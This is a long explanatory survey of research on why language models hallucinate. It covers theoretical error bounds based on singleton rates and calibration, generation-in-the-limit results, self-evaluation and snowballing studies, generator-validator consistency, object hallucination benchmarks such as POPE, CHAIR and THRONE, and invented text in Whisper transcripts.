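The bound is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small for a base model because pretraining minimizes the average of −log p̂ over the training texts. They consider multiplying the probability of every response above the threshold by a factor *s*, then rescaling all probabilities to total 1, and show that δ equals the steepness of the training loss at *s* = 1. For example, if a model puts 50% of its probability above the threshold but only 48% of the training data lies there, δ is 0.02 and a slightly smaller *s* would lower the loss. When training has reached a minimum, no small change in *s* can lower the loss, so δ is 0.

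The argument requires a model flexible enough to make that adjustment. Someone with access to the training data and the model's probabilities can check the result by comparing how often training texts and generated texts exceed the threshold. A small δ doesn't show that a model is good, because a model that gives every plausible response the same probability also has a δ of zero.

Adding "I don't know" to the training data reduces hallucination only to the extent that the data uses it. If the training text gives a date half the time for people whose birthdays the model can't know, and "I don't know" the other half, a model that matches the text will also give a date half the time, and that date will nearly always be wrong.

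### Facts that appear once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because a person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate the generation error from the training data alone, using the singleton rate. This is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples.

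Suppose ten training examples state birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two each come from the obituary of a different person who appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is the share of examples that are singletons, so it is 2/10, or 20%, even though two of the four people appear only once.

The Good–Turing estimate goes back to Alan Turing and to I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 in a paper about counting species. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 15 are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 15%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a sample of text estimates the missing mass, which is how much of the distribution the sample has missed.

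For arbitrary facts, the theorem becomes:

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

This bound holds with a probability of at least 99%, where sr is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and a δ of zero, at least 18% of the model's answers about birthdays must be false. With a million examples the minimum drops to about 7.7%, and with 10,000 there is no guaranteed minimum, because the third term alone is about 0.9.

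The proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, relies on the fact that training can't depend on an answer that isn't in the data. The mathematics is therefore the same as if someone drew each missing birthday at random after training. A classifier fixed before the draw is right about such a person half the time on average, so its Is-It-Valid error is about half the missing mass. The factor of two in the main theorem doubles this to the whole missing mass.

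Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error is only slightly above the singleton rate. It memorizes every answer it has seen. For unseen questions, it abstains at the same rate as in the training distribution and otherwise picks a date at random. So the singleton rate is close to the lowest error a calibrated model can have on these facts. The singleton rate also explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong. Capitals appear so often in the training data that their singleton rate, and therefore the lower bound on error, is about zero.

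### Generative calibration

The singleton theorem extends an earlier theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, to cover prompts and abstention. The central concept of the earlier paper is generative calibration, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to groups of statements with their probabilities in the training distribution.

For example, suppose a model gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of 0.01%, or 10% in total. It is calibrated on this group if the 1,000 statements together make up 10% of the training distribution. This can be true even if 100 of them are true and account for all of that 10%, while the other 900 are false and never occur. The model is then calibrated, but the 900 false statements make up 9% of its output.

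Formally, Kalai and Vempala group together all statements to which the model gives equal probability, and spread each group's true share evenly over its members. The model's miscalibration is the distance between its own distribution and this smoothed version of the true one. Leaving out small terms, they proved that

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration

where the monofact rate is the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

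One example is the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction. If the same model wrote such sentences by itself, nearly all of them would be false. Training a model to predict text rewards it for matching what people tend to say about lunch, and in most cases that is all it can learn.

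The proof assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. It therefore doesn't cover statements like 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to get such statements wrong.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that under these assumptions, a model can be sure of avoiding hallucination only if it never outputs anything outside its training data. Giving up calibration isn't enough by itself. If one unseen statement in 365 is true, then on average 364 in 365 of the model's new statements will be false, however it distributes its probability among them.

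That conclusion depends heavily on treating all unseen statements as equally likely, which would also make discoveries almost impossible. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop this assumption for a "frontier" of statements that the data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If the statements a model proposes from this frontier have a 50% chance of being true, it would average one discovery for each falsehood, and at 75% it would average three. When they trained models on materials science and gene regulation data with different monofact rates, higher rates consistently led to more correct predictions of results that the models couldn't have seen. A high monofact rate therefore leads a model to generate statements that go beyond its data, and these are mostly false only where the data gives no clue about what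 is true.

### Simulations with films and biographies

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on models small enough to let them control the training data completely. They began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, taken from the film database IMDb. A generated statement counted as a hallucination if it didn't match a real film record.

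Miao and Kearns trained each model on 10,000 statements and varied how often facts repeated. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% in a nearly straight line. It stayed below the monofact rate because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

They then deliberately increased miscalibration while keeping the monofact rate fixed. Their method, called upweighting, counts some training examples an extra time. Upweighting 312 examples, about 6% of the training data in that experiment, cut hallucination by half in some cases. Upweighting every training example had no effect, because it left the relative frequencies unchanged.

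In the more realistic experiments, Miao and Kearns trained four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 invented biographies, with details such as a birth date, a college and an employer. In one run with T5-small, 27.65% of the facts were monofacts. They trained the model normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each. Miscalibration rose, and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

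They also measured how often the model failed to complete a prompt such as a name followed by "'s birthday is". After upweighting, this error rate stayed about the same. Without upweighting, it continued to fall slowly, but hallucination in free writing stayed high. A tester who measured only recall would therefore have preferred the model without upweighting, even though it invented more facts when it wrote freely.

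The simulations support the general relationship better than they support upweighting as a remedy. Late upweighting reduced hallucination in the T5 models but increased it in the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots. The GPT-2 models improved by 8% to 10% with early upweighting. Combining early and late upweighting helped neither family. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may start to bring up the repeated facts too often, and they haven't tested other kinds of fact. All four models are also old and tiny by current standards. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the bound, reviewed the paper for the journal, so more distant critics have yet to review it.

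Their explanation is that upweighting makes a model overconfident about a few facts it has learned, so it samples less from the rest, where it is uncertain. Other changes to the distribution can make false claims more common. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied training that adds noise to limit how much a model learns from any single example. The noise spread the model's predictions over more words. On Wikipedia articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims from a normally fine-tuned model were correct, compared with 31.6% under the stricter of two privacy settings. The private models learned a fact only if it recurred several times in training.

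### Two meanings of calibration

Confidence calibration helps a model decide when to abstain, while generative calibration forces a base model to hallucinate. These effects are consistent because the two kinds of calibration involve different comparisons. Confidence calibration, which a weather forecaster also needs, compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. Generative calibration compares the model's output with its training text.

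The birthday model from earlier can show the difference. It knows the answers to 80% of the questions, and the training data always names a date. Here are three things it could do with the remaining 20%:

| | Name a random date | Always say 1 January | Say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.1% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Generation error | 19.9% | 19.9% | 0% |
| δ | 0 | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| Lower bound on generation error | 19.5% | None | None |
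| Confidence in these answers | 0.27% | 100% | Not applicable |
| Share of these answers that are right | 0.27% | 0.27% | Not applicable |

The model that names random dates is calibrated in both senses. It gives each date a probability of 0.27% and is right 0.27% of the time, so its low probabilities show that its answers are unreliable. It still names a date because the training text does. Someone with access to those probabilities could have the model abstain whenever its confidence is low, which would turn it into the model in the last column. That model's confidence is still calibrated on the questions it answers, but its output no longer resembles its training data, so the bound no longer constrains it.

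A model that always says "1 January" also escapes the bound, but it is wrong just as often. A model needs a large δ to avoid these errors, but a large δ doesn't guarantee that it will. Accuracy is almost the same in all three columns, so it doesn't show which model never hallucinates.

Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show post-training harming calibration, and describe them as consistent with their theory. But they point out that the charts show confidence on a multiple-choice test, not generative calibration, so the charts need to be read with some care. The theorem doesn't require post-training to damage confidence calibration, and a developer could try to preserve that calibration while teaching the model to abstain.

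Kalai and colleagues give two extreme examples of how confidence calibration differs from hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, and one that is always right but always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

### A perfect classifier can generate falsehoods

The theorem sets a minimum for the generation error, so a low err_iiv doesn't imply that a model rarely hallucinates. For example, a model could give the right birthday a probability of 0.5% and divide the other 99.5% equally among the 364 wrong dates. Each wrong date would get about 0.2734%, just under the threshold of 0.2747%. As an Is-It-Valid classifier, this model would accept every right date and reject every wrong one, so its err_iiv would be zero, but 99.5% of the birthdays it generated would be false.

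This model fits its training data very poorly, with a δ of 0.995. If δ were zero, a model that classified perfectly could not generate errors, because all of its probability would have to lie above the threshold, where every response would be valid. Good classification therefore protects against false generation only if the model also draws its answers from the responses it would classify as valid.

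The error rate err_iiv differs from a model's error rate on a benchmark. The wrong examples in the Is-It-Valid problem are random errors, while the wrong options in a multiple-choice test are often chosen to be tempting. The classifier also uses the model's raw probabilities and a fixed threshold, whereas a chatbot asked "Is this true?" may reason its way to a different verdict. So if a model scores 90% on a multiple-choice test, we can't double its 10% error rate to conclude that at least a fifth of what it writes is false.

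The bound limits how accurate base models can be, but most people use post-trained ones. Post-training can make δ large enough that the bound no longer forces errors. In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said there was no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucination to zero. Kalai and colleagues' explanation for why it hasn't concerns how tests score models.

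The theorem also leaves out some causes of error. Training data contains falsehoods, and questions can be unlike anything in it. A model may also mistake a trick question about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead for its more familiar version, or face a problem that no computer could solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking strong encryption. Kalai and colleagues expect these factors to push error rates above the theorem's minimum.

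### Invented citations

References to books and articles that don't exist are among the best-known hallucinations, and the singleton rate doesn't explain them well. Authors want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on a CV, a university page and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore expected few references to appear exactly once in the training data, apart from those published very recently. With a singleton rate near zero, the bound allows a model to get every reference right.

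Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may cause the errors, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their framework allows for this, since a classifier can also fail because it is the wrong kind of model for the task. They illustrate it with trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so its predictions are the same for both, although the first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind".

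For questions with exactly one valid response and C options, the corresponding theorem is:

err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt

where opt is the lowest Is-It-Valid error that any model of the given type can reach. With two options and a trigram model, opt is 1/2, so the model must be wrong at least half the time. More data wouldn't help, but a model that could see further back would have no difficulty.

DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" seems to be a modern case of a model poorly suited to its task. The model receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out before counting and reliably gets it right. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that the task needed a better model, not more data.

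The explanation is plausible for citations but less well supported, because no similar comparison supports it there. If it is correct, letting a model look up references should help even when the database contains nothing beyond the training data. Kalai and Vempala make this point in support of letting models look facts up while generating text.

### Language generation in the limit

Another branch of theory studies generation without probabilities. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan described a game between an adversary and an algorithm. The adversary picks a secret "language" (an infinite set of strings) from a collection known to both sides. It then reveals the strings one at a time, and after each one the algorithm must output a string that the adversary hasn't yet revealed. The algorithm wins if, from some point on, everything it outputs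 belongs to the secret language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can win for any countable collection of languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This surprised researchers because work from the 1960s to the 1980s had shown that the harder task of identifying the language is often impossible. Suppose the secret language is all the multiples of some unknown number, and the first two strings are 12 and 18. The number could be 1, 2, 3 or 6. An algorithm that outputs only further multiples of 12 will never make a mistake in any of these cases, but it will also never output 30, which belongs to the language in all of them.

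Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm starts with broad but partly invalid output, then gives up breadth to stay valid as it sees more examples, as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas describe in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a generator could be both valid and broad, meaning that it could eventually produce every unseen string in the language. For many collections of languages it can't, so a model that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid strings or miss some valid ones. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) covers several definitions of breadth, including one for which Charikar and Pabbaraju constructed a collection on which every algorithm fails.

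The conflict is milder if the generator doesn't have to cover everything. Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that wins the game for every countable collection and outputs at least half of the secret language, measured as a long-run density. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it can't output strings that the adversary has already revealed.

These results allow only a finite number of errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the algorithm make errors forever, as long as their long-run rate does not exceed a given limit. Even a rate of zero allows infinitely many errors. An algorithm that errs at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stops making errors, but the share of its outputs that are wrong approaches zero. Panigrahi and colleagues proved that some uncountable collections cannot be generated with finitely many errors but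 can be generated with an error rate of zero. For every higher rate up to 100%, some collection requires at least that rate. In the most extreme case, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

Panigrahi and colleagues noticed that an algorithm can lower its hallucination rate by repeating correct strings, even if most of its distinct strings are wrong. They therefore studied a version without repetition and found the same hierarchy of rates. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) considers whether strings also appear soon enough, and concludes that hallucination makes breadth possible and that algorithms can minimize hallucination but not eliminate it.

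These results don't give an error rate for a chatbot, because they assume that the languages are infinite sets of strings, that the adversary may present the strings in the least helpful order, and that the algorithm can't abstain. They do suggest caution with interventions like upweighting, since a model that keeps repeating a few well-learned facts will produce fewer true statements as well as fewer false ones.

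### Is hallucination inevitable?

"Hallucination is Inevitable", a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues (not the Xu cited earlier on definitions), argues that language models cannot avoid hallucinating. It counts any answer other than the one correct answer as a hallucination. It represents a possible world as a function from questions to answers, and proves that for any language model there is a possible world in which the model answers infinitely many questions wrongly.

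In a 2025 reply, Xu accepts that the proof is valid but objects to its premises. Infinitely many errors require infinitely many questions, whereas real inputs and outputs have a limited length. In theory, a large enough training set could contain every case. Most questions also have more than one acceptable answer. Xu also cites a reply in which Suzuki and colleagues proved that enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. An error that is unavoidable on some input can still be so rare that nobody encounters it.

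Kalai and colleagues respond with the example of a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8 without ever hallucinating. Their theorem implies that it must be badly calibrated in the generative sense, but its users wouldn't mind. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

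Xu still thinks hallucination is inevitable, for a reason that the database doesn't address. If someone tells a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, it ought to be able to work out 1 × 2, even though that question isn't in its records. A system that does this must generalize, and generalizations from limited experience sometimes fail. Xu borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until someone slaughters it. A second model that checks the first wouldn't remove the problem, because the checker also has to generalize.

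The two sides mostly answer different questions. The database example shows that a system can avoid hallucination if it may decline any question, while Xu's argument is about systems that must handle situations unlike those they have seen. A system that generalizes but abstains when its confidence is low falls between these two cases. It will still make some confident mistakes if the world changes in a way its confidence doesn't reflect, as happened with the turkey. But Xu's argument doesn't give a minimum rate for such mistakes, and neither does Kalai and colleagues' bound, because it no longer applies once a model abstains more often than its training data does.

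## Tests in which recognition accuracy and fabrication come apart

The theorem linking classification to generation allows a model to recognise every error and still generate falsehoods. Experiments show how large the gap between recognising and generating errors is in practice. Some researchers have one model produce answers and then judge them. Others take a system with a low average error, such as a speech recogniser, and look for invented content that the average hides.

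The two measures often improve together, since more capable models tend to do better at most things. But several studies have found models or training methods that do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Models that judge their own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had language models judge their own answers on tasks including trivia, arithmetic, word problems and short computer programs. The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question again with its "proposed answer" and two options, true and false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

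Answers that the largest model judged more than 50% likely to be right were right much more often than its answers overall. This gap grew with model size. Larger models were better both at answering and at judging their own answers, and Kadavath and colleagues concluded that judging improves faster than answering.

However, the models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from others. Without worked examples in the prompt, they usually gave a probability close to 50%. Models of every size were also better at marking answers from smaller models. A model often rates its own mistakes as plausible, so a test that uses mistakes from another source can make its judgment look better than it is.

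Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On Lambada, a test of completing passages from stories, its AUROC was only 0.606, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. A model that predicts well whether its answers will be right on one kind of task may therefore do so poorly on another. Training on three more kinds of task, including Lambada, improved the Lambada AUROC to 0.853 and the Brier score to 0.108.

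*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) describes a test with false sentences that models wrote on request, for example by changing a person's birthplace from Scotland to Ireland. When researchers asked whether each sentence contained misinformation, GPT-4 flagged only 23% of the false ones. Reasoning step by step raised this to 58%, but it also raised the share of true sentences wrongly flagged from about 4% to about 10%. Because the errors were deliberate, the results may not show how well GPT-4 would spot its own spontaneous ones.

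How good would a model's judgment have to be to prevent most false answers? Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published AUROC values for separating right answers from wrong ones by the model's confidence. On realistic factual questions, most were between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and abstained when its confidence was low:

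| AUROC of the model's confidence | Correct answers lost in cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | less than 5% |

Real models' confidence scores may be distributed differently, so these losses are only illustrative. But they help explain why a developer might leave errors in place even if the model can recognise many of them, since a product that withholds half of its correct answers is much less useful.

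### Snowballing

A model can also make a false claim that it would reject if asked about it separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues tested this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and another whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one particular city to another.

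ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered "yes" or "no" in their first word more than 95% of the time, then gave a justification. When the answer was wrong, the justification was wrong too. For example, GPT-4 answered that 10,733 wasn't prime and gave 3 × 3,577 as its factorization. When asked in a new conversation whether 10,733 was divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
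| Questions answered correctly | 39.9% | 16.6% |
| False claims it rejected in a new conversation | 67.4% | 87.0% |

GPT-4 was better at recognising its false claims, but it made more of them. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for when a model commits to a wrong answer and then invents support for it. They argue that this happens because questions like these need several steps of reasoning, which a model can't work through if it answers in its first word.

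The figures exaggerate both sides of the contrast. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a slight preference for "yes" or "no" could greatly change a model's accuracy. The recognition score covers only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would score 100%. The models would also have to accept true claims to show good judgment.

Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on the prime questions and 30% on the flight questions. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time.

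Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing in longer writing too. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested this by checking the claims in long answers against the web. The table shows results for three Qwen3 models on LongFact++ questions. The rate in the last column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported claims at the end | Supported claims overall |
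|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% | 75.2% |

The larger models made fewer unsupported claims than the smaller ones, even at the end of an answer, so the results don't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. Accuracy at the start of a long answer was a poor guide to accuracy at the end, especially for the larger models, which got worse faster as they wrote.

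Unsupported claims also tended to follow one another. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim and about half the time after an unsupported one. Chakrabarti found the same pattern within answers that contained both kinds of claim, which makes it less likely that hard topics alone explain it.

Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another one than for the first in a run. The follow-on claims were nearly four times as common. A detector based on this measure is therefore worst at finding the most common kind of false claim. (Kim and colleagues similarly found that detectors miss more confident errors than hesitant ones.)

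### Generator–validator consistency

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "false" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured how often models contradict themselves in this way. They prompted a model to answer a question as a "generator", then prompted the same model to judge the answer as a "validator".

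A model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent. To prevent this, the researchers sometimes asked the generator for a deliberately wrong answer, which the validator had to reject. In other tasks, they gave the validator two options in random order, so guessing would score about 50%.

On average, GPT-3.5 was consistent 79% of the time, GPT-4 76% and Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, 60%. Consistency varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 scored 95% on trivia but 52% on a task in which it had to write in character and then identify the character.

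A model that gives a wrong answer and then approves it is consistent but inaccurate. In this study, however, consistency and accuracy improved together. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B further on its own consistent pairs, without telling it which answers were right. Its consistency rose to over 90%, the quality of its answers improved by roughly 15%, and its accuracy as a validator rose by about 6%. An answer that a model both gives and approves is more likely to be right, so these pairs were better training material than its answers in general.

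*RankAlign* (2025) measures consistency by the correlation between generator and validator scores across many possible answers, instead of using a single yes-or-no check. But even a perfect model might not have a high correlation. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a question to which both helium and oganesson are correct answers. A validator should approve both, but a generator will produce helium more often because it is more common in text. A low probability of generating an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model would classify it as false.

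### Facts that models recognise but can't produce

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how the gap between recognising and producing facts arises. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a nonexistent disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. They regularly tested whether the models could produce each fact, accept it and reject a false version.

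The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. For part of the training, recognition was well above chance while production was near zero. Production also declined more when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5.4 when they asked about the scores of basketball games from around 2013. The model produced the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the false ones, for an average recognition accuracy of 84%.

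Most of the difference between 84% and 50% could come from guessing. A model that knew half of the scores and guessed at random on the rest would average 75% on the yes-or-no questions, but would give only about half of the exact scores correctly. GPT-5.4 may also have abstained on some questions, so the 50% doesn't show that it made up the other half of the scores. The invented facts are stronger evidence, because some models recognised them but could hardly ever produce them.

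The gap nearly closed for facts that appear often in text. For instance, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did well at both tasks on recent stock market closing prices, but did well at neither on winning lottery numbers from the early 2000s. More reasoning didn't close the gap.

Models can also be worse at recognizing a wrong answer than at avoiding it when they write. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the open models with a new answer to an old question, the models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as true alongside the new one. A yes-or-no test would have revealed an error that didn't appear in their written answers.

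### Knowing the facts but choosing wrongly

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use facts they had already recalled correctly. Each of 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a detail that ruled one out. The model had to choose between the two names. Separate questions tested whether it could recall the facts behind that detail.

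| Model | Wrong choices | Wrong when it knew both facts | Wrong when it missed at least one | Share of wrong choices made despite knowing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high reasoning | 3.2% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80.4% |

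Knowing the facts helped every model a great deal, so accuracy on the simple questions predicted accuracy on the harder ones, but didn't guarantee it. Gemini made few errors, and 80.4% of them were on questions where it knew both facts. This share was the highest of any model because Gemini knew both facts for almost every question. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have favoured it. When Hu and colleagues included full profiles of both scientists in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors.

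This test is less relevant to fabrication than its title suggests, because the models chose between two names, as a classifier would. Hu and colleagues say their conclusions don't cover open-ended fabrication or failures to abstain. But the test shows that a model can answer separate factual questions correctly and still err on a task that depends on the same facts.

### Objects in images

Researchers have compared the two kinds of test most directly in vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and write text. These models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture.

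POPE tests vision-language models with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a traffic light in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are in the image. The rest are about absent objects that are chosen at random, common across the image collection, or likely to appear alongside objects in the image. The last group is the hardest, since a model may wrongly answer that there is a chair when the image shows a dining table.

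CHAIR, an older measure, checks free-form image descriptions. A program searches each description for the names of 80 kinds of object and their synonyms, then compares the matches with labels that people have attached to the image. One version of the score is the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the image, and another is the share of descriptions that mention at least one such object.

A model can get a low CHAIR score by mentioning very little, so *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends reporting it with a measure that also accounts for the real objects a caption leaves out. The program can also score a description incorrectly. It counts "toilet seat" as a chair, and it treats a remark that a fruit display would attract shoppers as a claim that the image contains people.

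Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, tried to fix both problems. They asked each model to describe 5,000 images in detail, then had three language models read each description and decide whether it implied that each of the 80 kinds of object was present. A verdict counted only if all three models gave the same answer to three different wordings of the question. In a comparison with human judgments, 96% of the hallucinations THRONE flagged were real, against 91% for CHAIR.

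Across 11 models, the rank correlation between THRONE and POPE was 0.2, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.4 between THRONE and POPE-C, a version of POPE that asks about all 80 kinds of object in every image. With so few models, either figure is compatible with a true correlation of zero or of 0.6. Both measured correlations are positive, so they don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the two kinds of hallucination are often anti-correlated.

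The scores below, for two versions of the LLaVA model, show more clearly how the tests can give conflicting results. Each score combines precision (the share of reported objects that are present) with recall (the share of present objects that the model reports). THRONE gives more weight to precision. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | POPE | POPE-C | THRONE | THRONE, less familiar images |
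|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.3 | 73.0 | 14.3 | 76.5 | 45.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.1 | 69.7 | 66.8 | 48.4 |
| LLaVA-1.3 with object listing | 82.8 | 21.7 | 81.5 | Not reported |
| LLaVA-1.5 with object listing | 86.7 | 73.7 | 84.1 | Not reported |

LLaVA-1.3 answered "yes" to almost every question about whether an object was in an image. When it was asked about all 80 kinds of object, only 7.7% of those it confirmed were there. But when it described an image freely, about 80% of the objects it mentioned were there. LLaVA-1.5 was far better at answering the questions and had the higher POPE score, but only about 70% of the objects in its descriptions were in the image.

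But that result depended on the images. On Objects365, a collection that developers rarely use for training, LLaVA-1.5 was slightly better than LLaVA-1.3 at describing images too.

The last two rows show a method that improved both measures. Kaul and colleagues trained the models to list which objects were present or absent, and roughly where, before answering questions or describing an image. The models did the same during the tests. This makes the two tasks more similar, because the model has to decide whether each object is there before it starts to write.

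Grounding, another proposed remedy for hallucination, trains a model to link words to regions of an image, for example by drawing a box around "the man in the red hat". Earlier claims that it reduces hallucination relied mainly on yes-or-no questions. In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) trained otherwise identical models with and without grounding, and found no consistent benefit on POPE and little or none in free captions.

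The two tests therefore agreed overall, but reporting only one part of POPE would have made grounding look either clearly helpful or clearly harmful. For a model built on Llama 3, one form of grounding raised accuracy from 65.6% to 71.7% on the hardest questions about less familiar images, but lowered it from 83.1% to 76.1% on questions about randomly chosen absent objects.

Unfamiliar images were also harder on both tests. For a model built on Vicuna, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image rose from 3.7% on COCO, a collection widely used in training, to 12.4% on Objects365, and its POPE accuracy fell.

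In more recent work, the two measures sometimes agree and sometimes disagree. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) presents a method that raised POPE accuracy by an average of 10.5% in two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. It also gave them the lowest CHAIR rates of the methods compared, with 10.0% and 14.2% of the objects they mentioned missing from the image.

By contrast, *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that invented a clock in a caption but answered "no" when asked whether the image contained one. The researchers asked models the same question about every object the models had invented, and removed the objects they then rejected. As in the study of snowballing, the models were asked only about false claims, so the results don't show how many real objects they would also have rejected.

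One reason an improvement may not carry over is that the two tests give a method different amounts of text to work with. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a model answers a POPE question in a single token. A method that looks for signs of error over many steps of text generation may therefore have little to work with in POPE, even if it works well on captions.

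### Invented sentences in Whisper transcripts

Speech recognition has a long-established average measure, the word error rate. It compares a transcript with what the speaker said and counts the words the system got wrong, left out or added:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, writes a transcript one token at a time, much as a chatbot writes an answer, so it can produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran it on 13,140 short clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio. In one clip, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, but Whisper's transcript included the words "terror knife" and a claim that he had killed a number of people.

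Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% of clips from other speakers. Clips with longer silences were more likely to contain invented text. The researchers judged that 38% of the inventions could be harmful, for example because they described violence or included made-up personal details.

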